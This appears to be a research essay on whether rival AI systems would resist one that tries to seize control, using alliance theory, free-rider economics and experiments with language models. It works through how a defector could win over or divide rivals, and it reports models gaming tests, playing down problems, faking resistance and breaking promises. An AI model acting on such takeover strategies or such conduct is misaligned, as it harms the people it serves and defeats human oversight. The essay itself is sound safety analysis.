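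Myopic rivals have a different weakness. A system that cares only about this year has no reason to defend next year's order, so the defector needn't promise it anything. But it isn't obvious how short-sighted such a system would be. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen distinguishes systems that want reward for a single action from systems that want reward over a whole training episode, which might cover many separate pieces of work. A system that regarded its entire deployment as one episode would have time to try to seize control itself, but it would also have something to defend. A third type wants to remain the system that developers choose to deploy. It would have a stake in stopping a defector that planned to replace it, though the defector could offer to keep it deployed.

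Myopic systems can still be useful guards if they are rewarded today for resisting. Carlsmith notes that looking for backdoors in code, or judging whether an action is suspicious, doesn't require caring about the distant future. Mallen observes that a system that wants only its own reward would readily report a copy of itself, because it gains nothing by covering for the copy. This stops working once attacks are too subtle for any human inspector to recognise, because the guard then earns nothing by reporting them. So the guard's resistance depends on how well people can check its work, but rivals were supposed to help precisely when people can't keep up.

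What a system stands to lose can also change while it is in use. Mallen worries that one copy might pick up an ambitious goal during a difficult assignment and pass it on to other copies through shared notes or memory files. A trait, though not a goal, has already spread in a similar way. For a time, xAI's Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X, and the habit spread from post to post. So a developer that tested before release how easily its systems were satisfied could be wrong about them a month later.

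### Whether present systems have a stake of their own

It is unclear whether today's AI systems want anything that a system that seized control could take from them. They sometimes behave as if they want good scores. Mallen lists models that write the expected test answers directly into their code, train on the test data or play down problems in their work. Researchers at Apollo Research have developed a way to measure reward-seeking, and their paper *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* distinguishes models that want reward from models that please their overseers now to achieve something else later. Only the second kind would have a long-term stake in whether another system took control.

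Mallen also asked Claude Opus 4.6 directly, giving it a short history question about the Stamp Act and a choice between a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for a good answer, and a 90 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it declined to choose. It said that it had no "persistent want for charity donations, praise, or money between turns". Two trials are very little evidence, and Mallen doubts that the answers are reliable because the model's summarised reasoning included a denial that it was a reward-seeker, which suggests that it thought such wants were unwelcome. If the answers were accurate, however, the model would have nothing of its own to lose in a takeover.

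Even a myopic system with no wants of its own could resist a defector on behalf of the people it serves. According to Thornley and MacAskill, AI companies currently aim for systems that follow instructions within certain constraints. A system that faithfully manages a bank's money therefore has a reason to oppose a defector on behalf of the bank's owners, customers and staff, who care about far more than this quarter. But it may oppose the defector only in the ways that its instructions cover. A bank's fraud-detection system would probably stop the defector from emptying an account, but might do nothing if the same defector bought a weapons factory.

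If rivals' interests are really those of the people they work for, the argument can no longer rely on self-interest alone, because rivals will resist only if they are faithful to those people. Suppose the system with 20 percent of the power uses that share for its owners but secretly wants paperclips. It gets none now, because its developer would retrain it or shut it down if it started making them. Its owners stand to lose at least 18 percentage points, but the system loses nothing by its own goals, and it would prefer any defector that offered it a few paperclips. If it only pretends to resist, the defector faces 50 percent of the power instead of 70, and the bid becomes worthwhile.

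Wages would give a misaligned system something to lose if another took control, as would the property and contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. Without these, much depends on whether different developers' systems become misaligned together. Carlsmith argues that one company's system is more likely to stay aligned when another's does not if the two were trained by notably different methods. Four rivals that stayed aligned might resist a system that tried to seize control, even if none of them wanted anything for itself. If a shared flaw in training had made all four misaligned, they might have no reason to defend the existing order, however much their goals differed.

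## Oppose, join or stand aside: what theories of alliance predict

A rival that would lose from another system's victory can oppose the bid for control, join it or stand aside. States have faced this choice for thousands of years with no higher authority to protect them, and scholars of international relations have long argued about what states usually do. Balancing means opposing the strongest or most threatening party, alone or in alliance, and bandwagoning means joining it. A state that leaves the fight to others but shares in the benefit is free-riding, or buck-passing.

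A conqueror's early victories create more enemies if states usually balance, and the same might be true for a defector among AI systems. If states usually bandwagon, early victories bring more allies, and even a modest success could decide the outcome.

### Security, threat and profit

Kenneth Waltz makes the best-known case for balancing in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argues that states want security above all and treat power as a means to it, so they prefer the weaker of two coalitions because the stronger one threatens them. On the weaker side, he writes, they are "both more appreciated and safer", a claim that Schweller disputes in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994).

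Taken literally, this rule implies that a wavering system in the five-system example should join the defector, because the four rivals united would be the stronger coalition, with 70 percent of the power against the defector's 30. Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) avoids this odd result by arguing that states balance against threats instead of power. In Walt's theory, the threat a state poses depends on its total power, how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. The theory explains why the winning coalitions in both world wars were larger than victory required.

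Total power applies easily to AI systems, and the ability to attack might mean skill at breaking into other systems' computers. Intentions are harder to judge because a patient defector would hide them. Nearness has no direct equivalent, though a defector that runs in a rival's data centre or manages the rival's electricity supply could harm it quickly.

The greatest threat to an AI system might also be something other than the defector. The political scientist Steven David, whose work Schweller discusses, argues that leaders of fragile states often side with a hostile foreign power because their enemies at home are more dangerous. A misaligned system could likewise side with the defector to balance against a developer that would retrain it.

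Walt concluded that states balance far more often than they bandwagon. Schweller objects that Walt's method made this result likely, because Walt defined bandwagoning as giving in to the source of danger and studied only states under serious threat. That left out states that join a conqueror for profit. Italy, for example, declared war on France in 1940 mainly for gain rather than for safety from Germany. That year, the British ambassador urged Stalin to help restore Europe's balance of power against Germany. Stalin replied that the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany, and that he would act to prevent its return.

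Schweller compares the cost a state would pay to gain more, *x*, with the cost it would pay to defend what it has, *y*:

*n* = *x* − *y*.

A satisfied state has a negative *n*, and a dissatisfied state has a positive one. Schweller sorts states into four types, named after animals. The scheme covers only states, but the last column of the table extends it to AI systems.

| Type | What it would pay for | Usual behaviour | Possible AI counterpart |
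|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Much to keep what it has, little to gain more | Balances, or passes the buck if it can | A system whose property and income serve its goals well |
| Lamb | Little for either purpose | Appeases, follows the trend or keeps its distance | A system that cares only about its present task |
| Jackal | Much to keep what it has, more to gain | Joins the likely winner for a share | A system that gets some of what it wants and would like far more |
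| Wolf | Far more to gain than to keep | Attacks, and accepts great risks | An ambitious system that now gets nothing it wants |

Schweller argues that the stability of an international system depends mainly on whether satisfied states are stronger than dissatisfied ones, and less on how evenly power is spread. In the five-system example, the effective number of AI systems is 4.4, but this offers little protection if most of the power belongs to those that dislike the existing order.

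### What the historical tests found

Walt's main evidence came from the Middle East and Southwest Asia after the Second World War, where, according to Schweller, every state constantly faced outside threats. Later researchers looked much further back and beyond modern Europe. Scholars had built balance-of-power theory on modern European history, so more European evidence could not show whether it held elsewhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) applied the theory to this wider history, and *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collected eight case studies from the same project. The cases include Assyria and its neighbours, Persia and the Greek city-states, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the Warring States of China, the Americas between 1400 and 1800, and East Asia between 1300 and 1900.

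Kaufman and colleagues count a state as balancing only if it acts to check a potential hegemon, a state that could come to control the others. They count allying with that state against a local enemy as bandwagoning, however threatening the enemy is. If balance-of-power theory were right, potential hegemons would usually have met enough resistance to preserve a balance. Instead, the outcome in the cases they studied "over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

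States might have tried to balance and failed, so Kaufman and colleagues also examine what states did before the hegemon won. They give several reasons why resistance might come late or fall short. States may be unsure which of their neighbours is the real danger. A weaker enemy nearby may worry them more than a stronger one far away. There may also be several potential hegemons at once, so that weakening one helps another to dominate.

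The five-system example shows this last problem. Suppose the four rivals defeat the system with 30 percent and divide its share in proportion to their power. The system that had 25 percent now has about 36 percent, more than the defeated system started with, so the system that began with 10 percent may not be any safer.

Even modern Europe fits the theory less well than its supporters believed. The historian Paul Schroeder examined about 300 years of European politics in a 1994 article and found that states often hid from threats, joined the stronger side or tried to solve the problem through law and institutions. In 1785, for instance, some of the smallest German states responded to pressure from Prussia and Austria by appealing to international law and trying to form a union of their own. Between 1600 and 1713, most states did not balance against France because they could not fight it on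 equal terms.

*History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder, 1995) is an exchange about what Schroeder's cases prove. The political scientists Colin and Miriam Elman accepted that states on the whole do not balance, and that this is a problem for Waltz's theory. But they pointed out that the states in Schroeder's cases were still reacting rationally to outside threats, and that Waltz expected balancing to fail under some conditions. Schroeder replied that if a theory fits every possible reaction, it cannot explain why states chose one over another. Similarly, knowing that AI systems would act in their own interest when another system tries to seize control is not enough to predict whether they would resist it.

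A review essay on four books about the balance of power, summarised in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, concluded that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. The evidence may be consistent with a weaker version, in which states feel some pressure to balance but a balance does not reliably follow. The weaker version is a sensible starting point for AI systems too. Some rivals would probably resist a bid for control, but history gives little reason to assume that enough would resist to stop it.

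### Why Napoleon met a coalition and Qin did not

Napoleon is a standard example of a conqueror whose success united other states against him, but they were slow to unite. Schweller describes how he attracted partners for years by sharing the gains from his victories. In 1806 he enlarged Bavaria, Baden and other middle-sized German states with land taken from tiny ones, and they joined him willingly. After defeating Russia at Friedland in 1807, he offered Tsar Alexander I a new frontier on the Vistula and control of Finland and European Turkey. Alexander became his ally, and when France fought Austria in 1809, he passed up the chance to decide the outcome.

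Prussia would have joined France too. Its foreign minister had proposed a three-way alliance with France and Russia against England, but Napoleon refused, took a third of Prussia's territory and kept troops in the rest. He later attacked partners, including Spain and Russia. In 1813 Prussia and Austria joined Britain and Russia against him, and by February 1814 the coalition had twice as many soldiers as France. Schweller argues that the coalition would never have formed if Napoleon had not attacked his own allies and neutral states.

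Qin, in the west of ancient China, never faced a lasting coalition. Its six main rivals formed alliances against it several times in the century before its final conquests, but Qin broke these up with separate deals. It cultivated good relations with distant states while attacking nearby ones. Between 230 and 221 BCE it conquered all six. Qi, the farthest away, mostly stood aside and was conquered last. Kaufman and colleagues take from the political scientist Victoria Hui the general point that a conqueror can reward some rivals for staying out, because each would rather leave the common defence to others.

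Both conquerors used rewards to divide their rivals. Qin kept them divided until they could no longer win, whereas Napoleon turned on states willing to serve him and left them strong enough to fight again. Geography also helped Napoleon's enemies, since he could not reach Britain or hold Russia. The historian Ludwig Dehio, whom Kaufman and colleagues cite, thought Europe kept its balance because powers at its edges, above all Russia and later the United States, repeatedly intervened. No comparable power rescued Qin's rivals.

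The five-system example shows how much a conqueror gains by fighting its rivals one at a time. Suppose that each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its power, that each fight destroys a tenth of what the two fighters hold, and that the winner turns everything left into power. The system with 30 percent attacks the others in order, from smallest to largest, while the rest stay out. Its chances in the four fights are about 90, 85, 84 and 85 percent, so it has a 55 percent chance of winning them all, which would leave it with 76 of the original 100 points. Its expected holding after the campaign is therefore about 42 points, compared with the 30 it has now. If it fought all four together, its expected holding would be only 14.

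A defecting AI system might find this kind of campaign easier than Qin did. The political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that states lose strength over distance, and that better transport and communications reduce the loss. Software on a fast network loses very little strength over distance. Conquered peoples also rebel, especially if they are attached to a local identity, but captured computers would run copies of the defector.

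Other features of AI favour the resisters. A rival with copies stored in several countries would survive the loss of one data centre, much as Prussia survived its defeat by Napoleon. New AI systems appear every few months, and one from an independent developer could strengthen the resistance, as Russia did in Europe. It would need enough computing power to affect the outcome and a goal that the defector did not share.

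### When weaker parties join the stronger side

Walt expects states to balance against a threat when they are strong enough to affect the outcome, allies are available and the outcome is still in doubt. If any of these conditions is missing, states become somewhat more likely to bandwagon, meaning they join the threatening side. In Schweller's cases, states also join for a share of the spoils, or keep their distance while the danger falls on someone else. AI systems differ from states in ways that affect each of these conditions.

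An AI system that opposed an attempt to seize control could have trouble finding allies, even if many other systems were willing to fight it too. Competing companies run the systems, and private messages between systems would look like collusion. A system that cannot contact the others has to guess what they will do. People may be easier to reach, since a system could report a suspected attempt to its own developer or users.

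A weak AI system could gain strength faster than a weak state can, because with access to spare computing power it could quickly start more copies of itself. States also balance against a stronger state by adopting its weapons and institutions. AI developers do something similar through distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. If distillation passes on goals as well as skills, a rival strengthened this way might no longer have a reason to resist the system it learned from.

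Even a strong rival may be badly organised for a fight. Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* finds that fragmented states are especially prone to overlooking a danger, choosing not to react to it, or reacting too feebly. A model that thousands of businesses run under different instructions is fragmented too. Each copy might recognise the defector as a threat but have the authority to commit only its own small share of the model's resources.

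A side can also gain support because others expect it to win. Romania entered the First World War in 1916 after a Russian victory over Austria, and Portugal and Savoy deserted Louis XIV during the War of the Spanish Succession. AI systems might change sides faster than states and closer together in time, because leading models tend to make the same mistakes. If they all overestimated a defector's strength, many might join it at once, making it as strong as they had thought.

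The same process can help the resisters. Schweller calls joining a side that has practically won "piling on", and argues that it strengthens the existing order when the winners are defending that order. The winners can also penalise neutrality. Turkey declared war on Germany and Japan in February 1945 because the Allies planned to bar countries from the conference organising the United Nations if they had not done so by 1 March. AI systems and governments that resisted a bid for control might similarly refuse to trade with systems that had stayed neutral.

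Walt found that foreign aid by itself did little to win allies in the Middle East. The rewards in Schweller's cases were often larger, such as half of Lombardy or a new frontier. AI systems have no such territory, but they could divide computing power, energy and money. Differences between their goals might make the division easier. A system that wants one factory kept running and a system that wants mathematical proofs could both get most of what they want, unlike two kings who both want all of Lombardy. The differences that give rivals a reason to resist a defector could therefore also help them share the spoils with it, if they trusted its promises.

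States are more inclined to wait when a danger will fall on others first. They may hope that the aggressor will exhaust itself, that its alliance will fall apart, that stronger states will act or that the aggressor's public will grow tired of war. Kaufman and colleagues also expect neighbours of a potential hegemon to balance more readily than distant states, which would have to send their forces farther. Among AI systems, the time between the first attack and the last could be very short if the defector spread through computer networks, or years if it took over one company or industry after another. AI systems might also see a bid directed mainly at people as no concern of theirs. Hoping that the aggressor's public will tire makes little sense if the aggressor consists of copies that share one goal.

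A state that joins a conqueror can later desert, and according to Schweller, unwilling partners tend to do so at the first opportunity. But an AI system that tried to seize control and had access to a partner's weights could retrain the partner to share its goals, so the partner would no longer want to desert. A rival that foresaw this and cared about its present goals would have a stronger reason to resist than most states have had. That reason is weaker for a misaligned system whose developer might retrain it anyway.

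Kaufman and colleagues expect moderately strong states to hedge, cooperating with a potential hegemon while encouraging others to take on the burden of resisting it. An AI system with several copies could go further by having one fight for the resisters while another helped the defector. If the copies shared a goal and each side rewarded its helpers, the system would gain something whoever won. Resisters would therefore need to know what a rival's other copies were doing before they relied on its help.

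### A joint bid in the five-system example

Suppose the system with 30 percent of the power is a wolf and the system with 20 percent is a jackal. They make a joint bid and agree to split the winnings 60 to 40, in proportion to their power. Each side's chance of winning is proportional to its power, as in the original version of the example, and a fight again destroys a tenth of the prize.

If everyone else fights, the two partners hold 50 percent of the power and face a united opposition with the other 50 percent. The joint bid is worth 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.45. The wolf's share of that is 0.27 and the jackal's is 0.18, less than the 0.30 and 0.20 they already have.

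If the two smallest systems are lambs and stand aside, only the system with 25 percent resists. The partners' chance of winning rises to 0.50 / 0.75, or two in three, and the bid is worth 0.60. The wolf gets 0.36 and the jackal 0.24, so both gain. If only the smallest system stood aside, the bid would be worth 0.50, exactly what the partners already have. The rule about bystanders therefore applies to a joint bid as well as to a bid by one system.

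In this version, the wolf does better if the jackal stands aside for nothing than if it joins and takes 40 percent of the winnings. A lone bid is then worth about 0.34 to the wolf, while a joint bid leaves it 0.27 when everyone else fights. The wolf would therefore gain more from a small promise to a contented rival that stands aside than from an ambitious partner.

Partners matter more if each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its power. The wolf and the jackal still gain nothing if the other systems, which hold 50 percent of the power, unite against them. But if the smallest system joins the wolf and the jackal, the three hold 60 percent, and their bid is worth 0.62, the same as for a single defector of that size. The smallest system's choice can therefore determine whether the bid is worth making.

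If the fight has already begun when the smallest system chooses a side, and each side divides its winnings in proportion to power, joining the wolf and the jackal is worth 0.104 to the smallest system and joining the resisters is worth 0.09. It therefore gains more by joining the wolf and the jackal, contrary to Waltz's rule. To win it over, the resisters would have to promise it about 23 percent of their winnings instead of 20. Being "more appreciated" on the weaker side could mean getting this larger share.

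The choice is closer before the fight. If the smallest system can prevent the bid by committing to resist, it keeps the 0.10 it already has. Joining would gain it only 0.004 more, so even slight doubt about the promises of the system seeking control should make it refuse.

### What language models advise states to do

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, asked seven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to make choices of this kind on behalf of states. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Putting different countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions. Jensen and colleagues averaged the answers within each scenario before combining them, so that scenarios with many pairs of countries would not dominate the results.

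Each alliance question offered a choice between balancing and one of three alternatives: bandwagoning, buck-passing or power maximization. Power maximization meant building up strength and using it aggressively to overturn the existing order. In one scenario, a country grows stronger and challenges the world's dominant power. A nearby state can resist the rising country to stop it from dominating the region, or support it in the hope of a better position in a new order.

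All seven models recommended balancing at similar rates. Balancing was the most common recommendation to each of the five countries that Jensen and colleagues examined most closely: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Russia and India. Bandwagoning often came second or third. Gemini recommended buck-passing to China, the United Kingdom and Russia more often than other models did. Power maximization was usually the least common recommendation, but not in the advice Alibaba's Qwen2 72B gave to China, the United States and India.

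Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that balancing came first partly because it was an option in every alliance question. The ranking alone therefore does not show that the models prefer balancing. If the three alternatives appeared equally often, a model answering at random would choose balancing half the time and each alternative about a sixth of the time.

The advice is also weak evidence of how a model would act for itself. None of the models stood to lose resources or gain a share of the spoils. In the escalation questions, they tended to recommend less force to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom, and Jensen and colleagues suggest that training data may explain such differences. A model trained on a great deal of writing about British foreign policy can advise Britain to balance without any tendency to balance on its own behalf. Even the values that models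 claim as their own predict their choices poorly. The models are also old, since Jensen and colleagues tested the commercial ones in December 2024.

The advice could still matter if it reflected a norm that the models would follow in practice. The English School of international relations attributes Europe's long balance of power partly to a shared belief that balance was right, and AI systems could have absorbed the same belief from their training text. But the benchmark would not show whether models would keep to that belief when offered something to abandon it. Reviewers removed wording that might push a model towards one answer and tried to make the options equally reasonable, whereas a real defector would offer each rival whatever was most likely to win it over.

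Simulations that let models act over several rounds resemble a rival's situation more closely, because each choice affects what the others do next. In some of the earlier crisis simulations that Jensen and colleagues review, models behaved unpredictably and even used nuclear weapons, but another study found that AI did not necessarily lead to escalation. Small changes in a prompt's wording could also change what models recommended. A defector that could try many wordings might therefore find one that persuaded a rival to join it, even if the rival usually chose to resist.

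## Why systems that gain from resistance may leave it to others

A rival can want a bid for control to fail but not help defeat it. If others defeat the bid, every system that would have lost from its success is safe, including those that did nothing. Economists call such a benefit a public good, because the parties that provide it can't easily keep it from those that don't. A rival that leaves the resistance to others is a free-rider, and unlike a contented rival, it has plenty to lose if the bid succeeds.

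Suppose the system with 20 percent of the power in the five-system example is deciding whether to join the other three rivals, which will fight either way. Each side's chance of winning is proportional to its power. If we ignore damage from the fight, each rival keeps its present share if the bid fails and loses everything if it succeeds. The defector has a 37.5 percent chance of winning if the system stays out and a 30 percent chance if the system joins. Joining therefore saves the system an expected 0.075 × 0.20 = 0.015 of all power, and it saves the other three, which together hold half, an expected 0.075 × 0.50 = 0.0375.

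The four rivals as a group therefore gain if fighting costs the system less than 5.25 points, but the system stays out if fighting costs it more than 1.5 points. If fighting costs it 3 of its 20 points, for example, the system would have a net loss of 1.5 points, while the other three rivals would gain a total of 3.75.

The defector attacks if it expects this system to free-ride, because the system holds more than a tenth of all power. Like a contented rival, the system would be better off if it could commit in advance to fighting.

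### Why the largest rivals pay the most

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of providing enough of a good that all its members share. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) applied this reasoning to military alliances in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. In their model, each country adds to its forces until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that country, ignoring what the unit is worth to its allies. As a result, the alliance has too little defence, and the countries that value defence most pay a larger share of the cost than they receive of the benefit. In a two-country example, Big Atlantis buys as much defence as it would buy alone. This is already more than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis buys nothing.

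NATO's budgets in 1964 roughly fitted the model. The United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence, Belgium 3.7 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Across the 14 members that Olson and Zeckhauser compared, countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage, with a rank correlation of 0.49.

The same thing happens in the five-system example if each rival that fights loses 7 percent of what it holds. A rival then fights only if joining would cut the defector's chance by more than 7 percentage points. The smallest system would cut it by about 3 points, so it stays out. Without that system, the one with 15 percent would cut the defector's chance from 40 to 33.3 percent, or 6.7 points, so it stays out too. The two largest rivals still fight, because the defector's chance would rise to 55 or 60 percent if either left. The defector now faces 45 percent of the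 power instead of 70, and its bid is worth 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36, more than the 0.30 it already has.

Large members of an alliance can't easily force small ones to contribute. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that a threat to leave a small ally undefended is hard to believe, because its fall would strengthen the enemy. The threat would be equally weak among AI systems if the one trying to seize control could run copies of itself on a captured rival's computers.

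Olson and Zeckhauser also describe conditions that weaken free-riding. In an all-out war, a country may want so much more defence that it doesn't cut its effort when its allies increase theirs. Britain kept up its effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States mobilised. Allies that distrust one another may also keep larger forces in case they later have to fight each other. AI systems with different goals would have the same reason to maintain strong defences. But a rival that built up its strength for a later conflict might hold it back when another system tries to seize control.

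Whether states leave resistance to others also depends on how dangerous the aggressor seems. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) argues that states leave others to stop a rising power because they want to avoid the burden of fighting or expect to gain on the states that exhaust themselves in it. Both reasons are stronger when defence seems easier than attack, because states then expect others to hold out without help. European leaders before 1914 expected quick, decisive offensives, so they tied themselves closely to their allies and joined the war at once. By 1938, leaders remembered the trenches and thought they could safely wait.

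On this account, AI systems would free-ride less if they expected a defector to defeat its victims within hours, and more if they expected a long struggle that others could handle. Christensen and Snyder add that before both world wars, leaders were almost exactly wrong about whether attack or defence had the advantage. AI systems would have even less experience to go on, since none would have seen a war between AI systems.

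### When one volunteer would be enough

Sometimes a single party can stop the harm. One system might be able to warn everyone about a planned takeover, for instance, or cut off the defector's access to a data centre. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game of this kind, in which everyone benefits if at least one player acts and loses if nobody does. Each player would prefer that someone else act.

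Suppose there are *N* systems, preventing the harm is worth *b* to each, and acting costs *c*. A system that acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. If every other system waits with probability *q*, a system that waits gets *b* unless all the others wait too, so waiting is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)). In the equilibrium where all systems behave alike, acting and waiting are worth the same, which means that *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody acts is then

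*q*^*N* = (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

If a system loses a tenth as much by acting as it gains from the harm being stopped, two systems each act 90 percent of the time, and the chance that neither acts is 1 percent. Ten systems each act only about 23 percent of the time, and the chance that none acts is about 8 percent. Adding systems can therefore make resistance less likely, even though any one of them could have stopped the harm.

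People do better than this. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people played the game once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was 10 euros and volunteering cost either 5 or 8. Theory predicts a volunteer in about half of the groups of 15 at the lower cost and a fifth at the higher cost, but all 12 of those groups had one, as did all four of the larger groups. These groups were safer than the groups of three, which had a volunteer 67 percent of the time at the lower cost and 41 percent at the higher.

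Some people may volunteer because they like to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) let people give up $1 or $4 to help someone who had missed out on a $10 bonus. Between 15 and 36 percent chose to volunteer at the first possible moment, even though someone else might have done it, with the share depending on the cost and on whether the helper would get public credit. Developers could try to train AI systems to be equally eager. But Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that such people solve the free-rider problem only when a task doesn't need wide participation. In the five-system example, no single rival can reliably defeat the defector, so one eager volunteer would not be enough.

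AI systems may also choose less independently than people do, whereas the formula assumes that each system decides separately. If ten copies of one model all received the same information and always made the same choice, the chance that nobody acted could rise from 8 percent to 77 percent. But copies that knew they would all choose alike would have no reason to wait for one another, and all of them might act.

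### What would make free-riding less likely

A rival with a very large stake may act regardless of what the others do. Among AI systems, this might be the defector's leading rival, or a model family whose copies share a goal. If the systems with 25 and 20 percent shared a goal, they would count the benefit to both, so the smaller one's fighting would be worth 0.034 to them, instead of the 0.015 it is worth to the smaller one alone. Differences in goals give rivals a reason to resist, but also more reason to free-ride on one another.

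It also helps if everyone can see who should act. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) reports an experiment on pairs of players with different costs of acting. When acting cost one player 20 and the other 80, for a benefit of 100, 84 percent of the lower-cost players acted, compared with 7 percent of the higher-cost players. In groups of five, where acting cost one player 40 and the others 50, only 30 percent of the lower-cost players acted, compared with 56 percent of the rest. A slight advantage may not be enough to show who should act, and in the five-system example the largest rival is only slightly larger than the next.

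Private rewards give a rival something it can't get by waiting. Portugal, one of NATO's poorest members, spent 7.7 percent of its national product on defence in 1964. Olson and Zeckhauser note that forces it raised to suppress the independence movement in Angola could also strengthen the alliance. Similarly, an AI system that worked for a security company could earn fees for stopping attacks. Resisters could also divide the defector's property among themselves. If the four rivals divided it in proportion to their power, fighting would be worth 0.075 to the system with 20 percent, five times as much as before. But the largest winner may then make the next bid for control.

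Punishing bystanders, for instance by refusing to trade with them, can be another task that everyone prefers to leave to others. Diekmann gives the example of a cartel in which one firm breaks the agreed price. The other firms all want it punished, but none wants to bear the cost. AI systems might reduce the burden of punishing by agreeing in advance to contracts that cut bystanders off automatically. This would require reliable records of which systems had helped.

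Actions that require little sacrifice are more promising. In the volunteer's dilemma, the chance that nobody acts is always below *c*/*b*, the ratio of what a system gives up by acting to what it loses if nobody acts, however many systems there are. If that ratio is one hundredth for reporting a suspected bid, ten systems would all stay silent only about 0.6 percent of the time. Any system with a channel to its developer could report, though someone would still have to do the harder work of stopping the bid.

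Developers and governments could also settle in advance which system acts first. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for this. It compared single AI agents with teams of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Anthropic model. In one task, they wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and it was impossible both to catch nearly all cases and to keep costs within the target. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and small for two less capable models.

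The agents tended to keep to their own assignments, and often ignored or explained away problems that a lone agent would have fixed. They had no conflicting goals, so this was not free-riding in the economic sense. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably solve the problem. The most effective fix was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. By analogy, telling all AI systems to resist takeovers may achieve less than naming one system and giving it the authority to act.

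Such rules are harder to enforce among systems that work for different companies. The systems could promise one another to act, but *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), whose games include a volunteer's dilemma, found that leading language models easily break public promises when it benefits them.

### Language models in public-goods games

Economists study free-riding with games in which each player can keep money or put it into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally, so the group does best if everyone pays in, but each player does best by keeping its money and taking a share of what others put in. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven copies of a language model played such a game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. It also chose between a group without sanctions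 and one in which members received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing one another. A punishment cost the punisher one token and the target three.

Conventional models contributed more than reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people had in an earlier experiment with a similar design, and the other conventional models contributed about 14. The reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed the least, and its agents gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 percent of their decisions and openly described free-riding as the best strategy. But two versions of o3-mini contributed moderate amounts, with little or no free-riding.

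Even the cooperative models did little punishing, which a coalition against a defector would need to do. People in the earlier experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. All the models rewarded more than they punished, and GPT-4o almost never punished. Rewards were enough to maintain cooperation among copies of a cooperative model, but they would do little to deter a defector that expected to gain control of everything.

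Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later work casts doubt on whether reasoning by itself produces free-riders. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 averaged a cooperation score of 91 with generous partners and 18 with partners who exploited them. Systems that behave this way might join a resistance that others had already joined, and abandon one that others were leaving. Models also still differ widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, and Teo (2026) reports in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that the most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as much as the least.

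Training and the threat of punishment can both change how much a model contributes to a public good. The report on *Avalon-M1* (2026) followed a small model through training that rewarded agents for their collective results. Without punishment, its average contribution in a public-goods game fell from 81 percent of its money to 31 percent within 50 training steps, and later recovered only partly. When the game allowed punishment, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout.

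The same model played a stag hunt, in which joint effort gives the highest reward, but only if others join. As training went on, fewer agents chose the joint effort and more mentioned the safety of a guaranteed reward, while mentions of self-interest did not increase. Rivals might likewise fail to resist a system that tries to seize control because they doubt that others will join them, even if they are willing to do their share.

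Other experiments suggest that some methods keep such groups cooperating better than punishment does. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reviews a simulated market of 18 AI agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly punishment. In another comparison it reviews, contracts and mediation sustained far more cooperation than reputation or repeated dealings. But contracts and mediation both need an enforcer, which a system seeking control might disable or capture.

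*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most resembles resistance to a takeover. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe may destroy everything they have kept. Four of the five models tested contributed about 20 units, an equal share of the target, at every positive level of risk, and four of the five contributed even when there was no risk. In the original experiment, groups of people reached the target half the time when the risk was 90 percent and never when it was 10 percent.

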